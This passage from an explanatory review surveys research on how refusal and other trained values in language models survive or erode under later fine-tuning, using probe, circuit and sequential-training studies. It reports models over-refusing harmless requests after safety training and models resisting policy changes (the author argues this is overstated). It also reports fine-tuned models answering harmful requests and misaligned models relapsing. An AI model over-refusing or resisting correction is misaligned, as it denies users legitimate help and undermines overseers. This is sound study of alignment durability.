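| Qwen2.5-7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the models had answered 2.1% and 3.2% of harmful requests. In both models, the random examples damaged safety more and left the model closer to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. But Llama remained much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues also found that large gradients pointed slightly towards the pretrained weights in the last layer, but not in the middle layers. These results partly support elasticity and suggest that the choice of examples matters as well as the amount of data.

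### A trace that behaviour doesn't show

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that a model that has returned to its original behaviour still keeps some effect of the training in between, which elasticity alone would not explain.

Their theory follows the probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, each answer is a single word and learning one word has no direct effect on the scores of the others. Let $a_i$ be the probability of word $i$ among the aligned answers, $b_i$ its probability among the rest, and $p_i$ its frequency in the training data. One training step then changes $S$ by

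$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

The first sum is the driving force, which depends on the new data. The other two make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned and the rest are spread evenly over ten words. If every aligned answer is the same stock phrase, the rebound force is −0.89. If the aligned answers are spread evenly over ten phrases, it is only −0.08. When only 10% of answers are aligned and both kinds are evenly spread, the force is +0.08, which pushes the model toward alignment. The formula has no term for pretraining. If the model trained on its own answers, the two forces would cancel exactly.

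The experimental results went in the predicted direction, though Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces in a large model. Models that had learned to misbehave returned to normal within a few steps of harmless training, just as safe models lost their safety when the training was reversed. Models that had learned to refuse with a fixed template also lost safety faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when both started with the same safety score and the later training data was unrelated to safety. Varied examples should therefore make safety training last longer.

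To test whether training leaves a lasting trace, the researchers first trained models towards some behaviour, such as safe answers or positive reviews. They then trained each model in the opposite direction until its score was close to where it had begun, and finally trained it on the first behaviour again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, even though all the models behaved almost identically at the start of the last stage. The researchers saw this with safety, misalignment and both positive and negative reviews. It resembles the quick return of plot twists in the story-writing models. Elasticity can explain why the behaviour disappeared, but not why the length of earlier training still affected how fast it returned.

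### Following refusal inside a model

Refusing harmful requests is narrower than a value such as honesty, but researchers have studied its internal mechanisms in more detail. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the refusal circuit of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during safety training. The circuit changed gradually, and its overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 0.60. Each search started from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which may have made the changes look smoother than they were. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studied small models that had learned two copying tasks and found that refusal relied on the components that had mattered most before refusal training. Sharing those components apparently made some models refuse the wrong task. Both studies suggest that safety training reuses and modifies existing circuits, but neither tracks those circuits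 through later training on a skill.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, including general instructions, code, mathematics problems and medical exam questions. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

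For each original model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It read the activations at the end of the user's request and again at the last position before the answer begins. They scored it by

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{typical spread within each group}}$$

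The table gives $d'$ after fine-tuning as a share of its original value, so 1 means no change.

| Test | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each new model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
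| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived even in models that answered most harmful ones. Just before the answer, the distinction shrank, and it shrank more in models that refused less (correlation −0.87). Some of this shrinkage is an ordinary effect of fine-tuning, since the signal for the request's length also weakened there. The retrained probe recovered part of the loss, so training had rearranged some of the information rather than removing it.

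The internal change also came early. Most of the drop in separation before the answer had occurred by step 25 of 200, compared with less than half of the eventual rise in harmful answers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) similarly reports that the direction associated with refusal drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, especially in the early stages.

This result falls between the predictions for modification and recruitment. The model still detects harm, but this has less influence on what it writes. A probe shows only what information is present, so it can't show whether training weakened the route from detection to refusal or strengthened a competing route. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of competition. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and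 became stronger. When the researchers copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 97% of the original preference for refusing. A large effect is expected there, because the model computes its next word directly from that layer. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, since it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

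Guo and colleagues also restored refusal with as few as ten safety examples, which supports the view that most of the mechanism for refusal was still there. This kind of safety training resembles the thin wrappers that fine-tuning put around older skills. A small change can redirect a model's behaviour without altering its underlying abilities, and a later small change can redirect it again. Developers therefore need to test safety after every round of training, including rounds that seem unrelated to it.

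In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested whether two models kept refusing harmful requests as they were fine-tuned in turn on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Without safety examples in the training data, both models ended up answering more harmful requests than at the start, and much of the variation between the six possible task orders depended on which task came last. The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. Training Mistral-7B on written refusals and helpful answers brought harmful answers 51 points below the original model's level, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53 points. Training it to match its original outputs on the same examples lowered harmful answers by 5 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.

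Matching the original outputs also kept Mistral's refusal direction closer to where it had been. But the models trained on written refusals were safer, even though the direction had moved further. After that training, Llama-3-8B's refusals hardly depended on the direction the researchers had identified. A value can therefore persist in behaviour even when the feature that seemed to carry it changes, so the converse of the first prediction doesn't hold.

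No published study appears to have traced the complete circuit behind a broad value, such as honesty, through later training on a skill. The work on refusal tracks single directions, probe readings or late layers. For values in general, researchers still infer from behaviour how changes in circuits relate to which values last.

### Uneven durability

Values weaken unevenly, even within one model. Cao and colleagues found that most models kept refusing harmful requests after training on mathematics or medical exams, whereas training on general instructions usually weakened refusal. Changing only the random seed altered the share of harmful requests answered by up to 26 percentage points. A fine-tuned model also kept refusing some harmful requests while answering others. The probe's scores on the original model were a poor predictor of which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, but its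 scores on the fine-tuned model, read just before the answer, distinguished answered requests from refused ones much better.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied decisions that resist deliberate change. They asked two chat models whether to remove or allow medical claims and social media posts, first without a policy and then under a more lenient or a stricter one. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 69% of its decisions to remove medical claims when the policy was more lenient, but only 10% of its decisions to allow them when the policy was stricter. Fine-tuning on the new policy increased the share of reversed decisions in two of eight cases and reduced it in the other six, although three of the eight had too little training data.

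These figures probably overstate the resistance. Barreto and colleagues treated every item the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, even if that policy gave no reason to remove it. The stricter policy on hate speech covered slurs and derogatory or offensive language. The study's percentages imply that, after fine-tuning, Llama removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts it had previously allowed, and 5 of the 99 that were neither. Llama seems to have learned the policy fairly well, but the study counts the 94 inoffensive posts it still allowed as resistance.

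The persistence of values helps a company that wants a model to stay honest, but hinders one that needs to correct a bias or stop needless refusals. Bad behaviour also leaves the lasting trace that Huang and colleagues found. After harmless training had brought misaligned models back to normal, those with a longer history of misaligned training relapsed faster when exposed to such training again.
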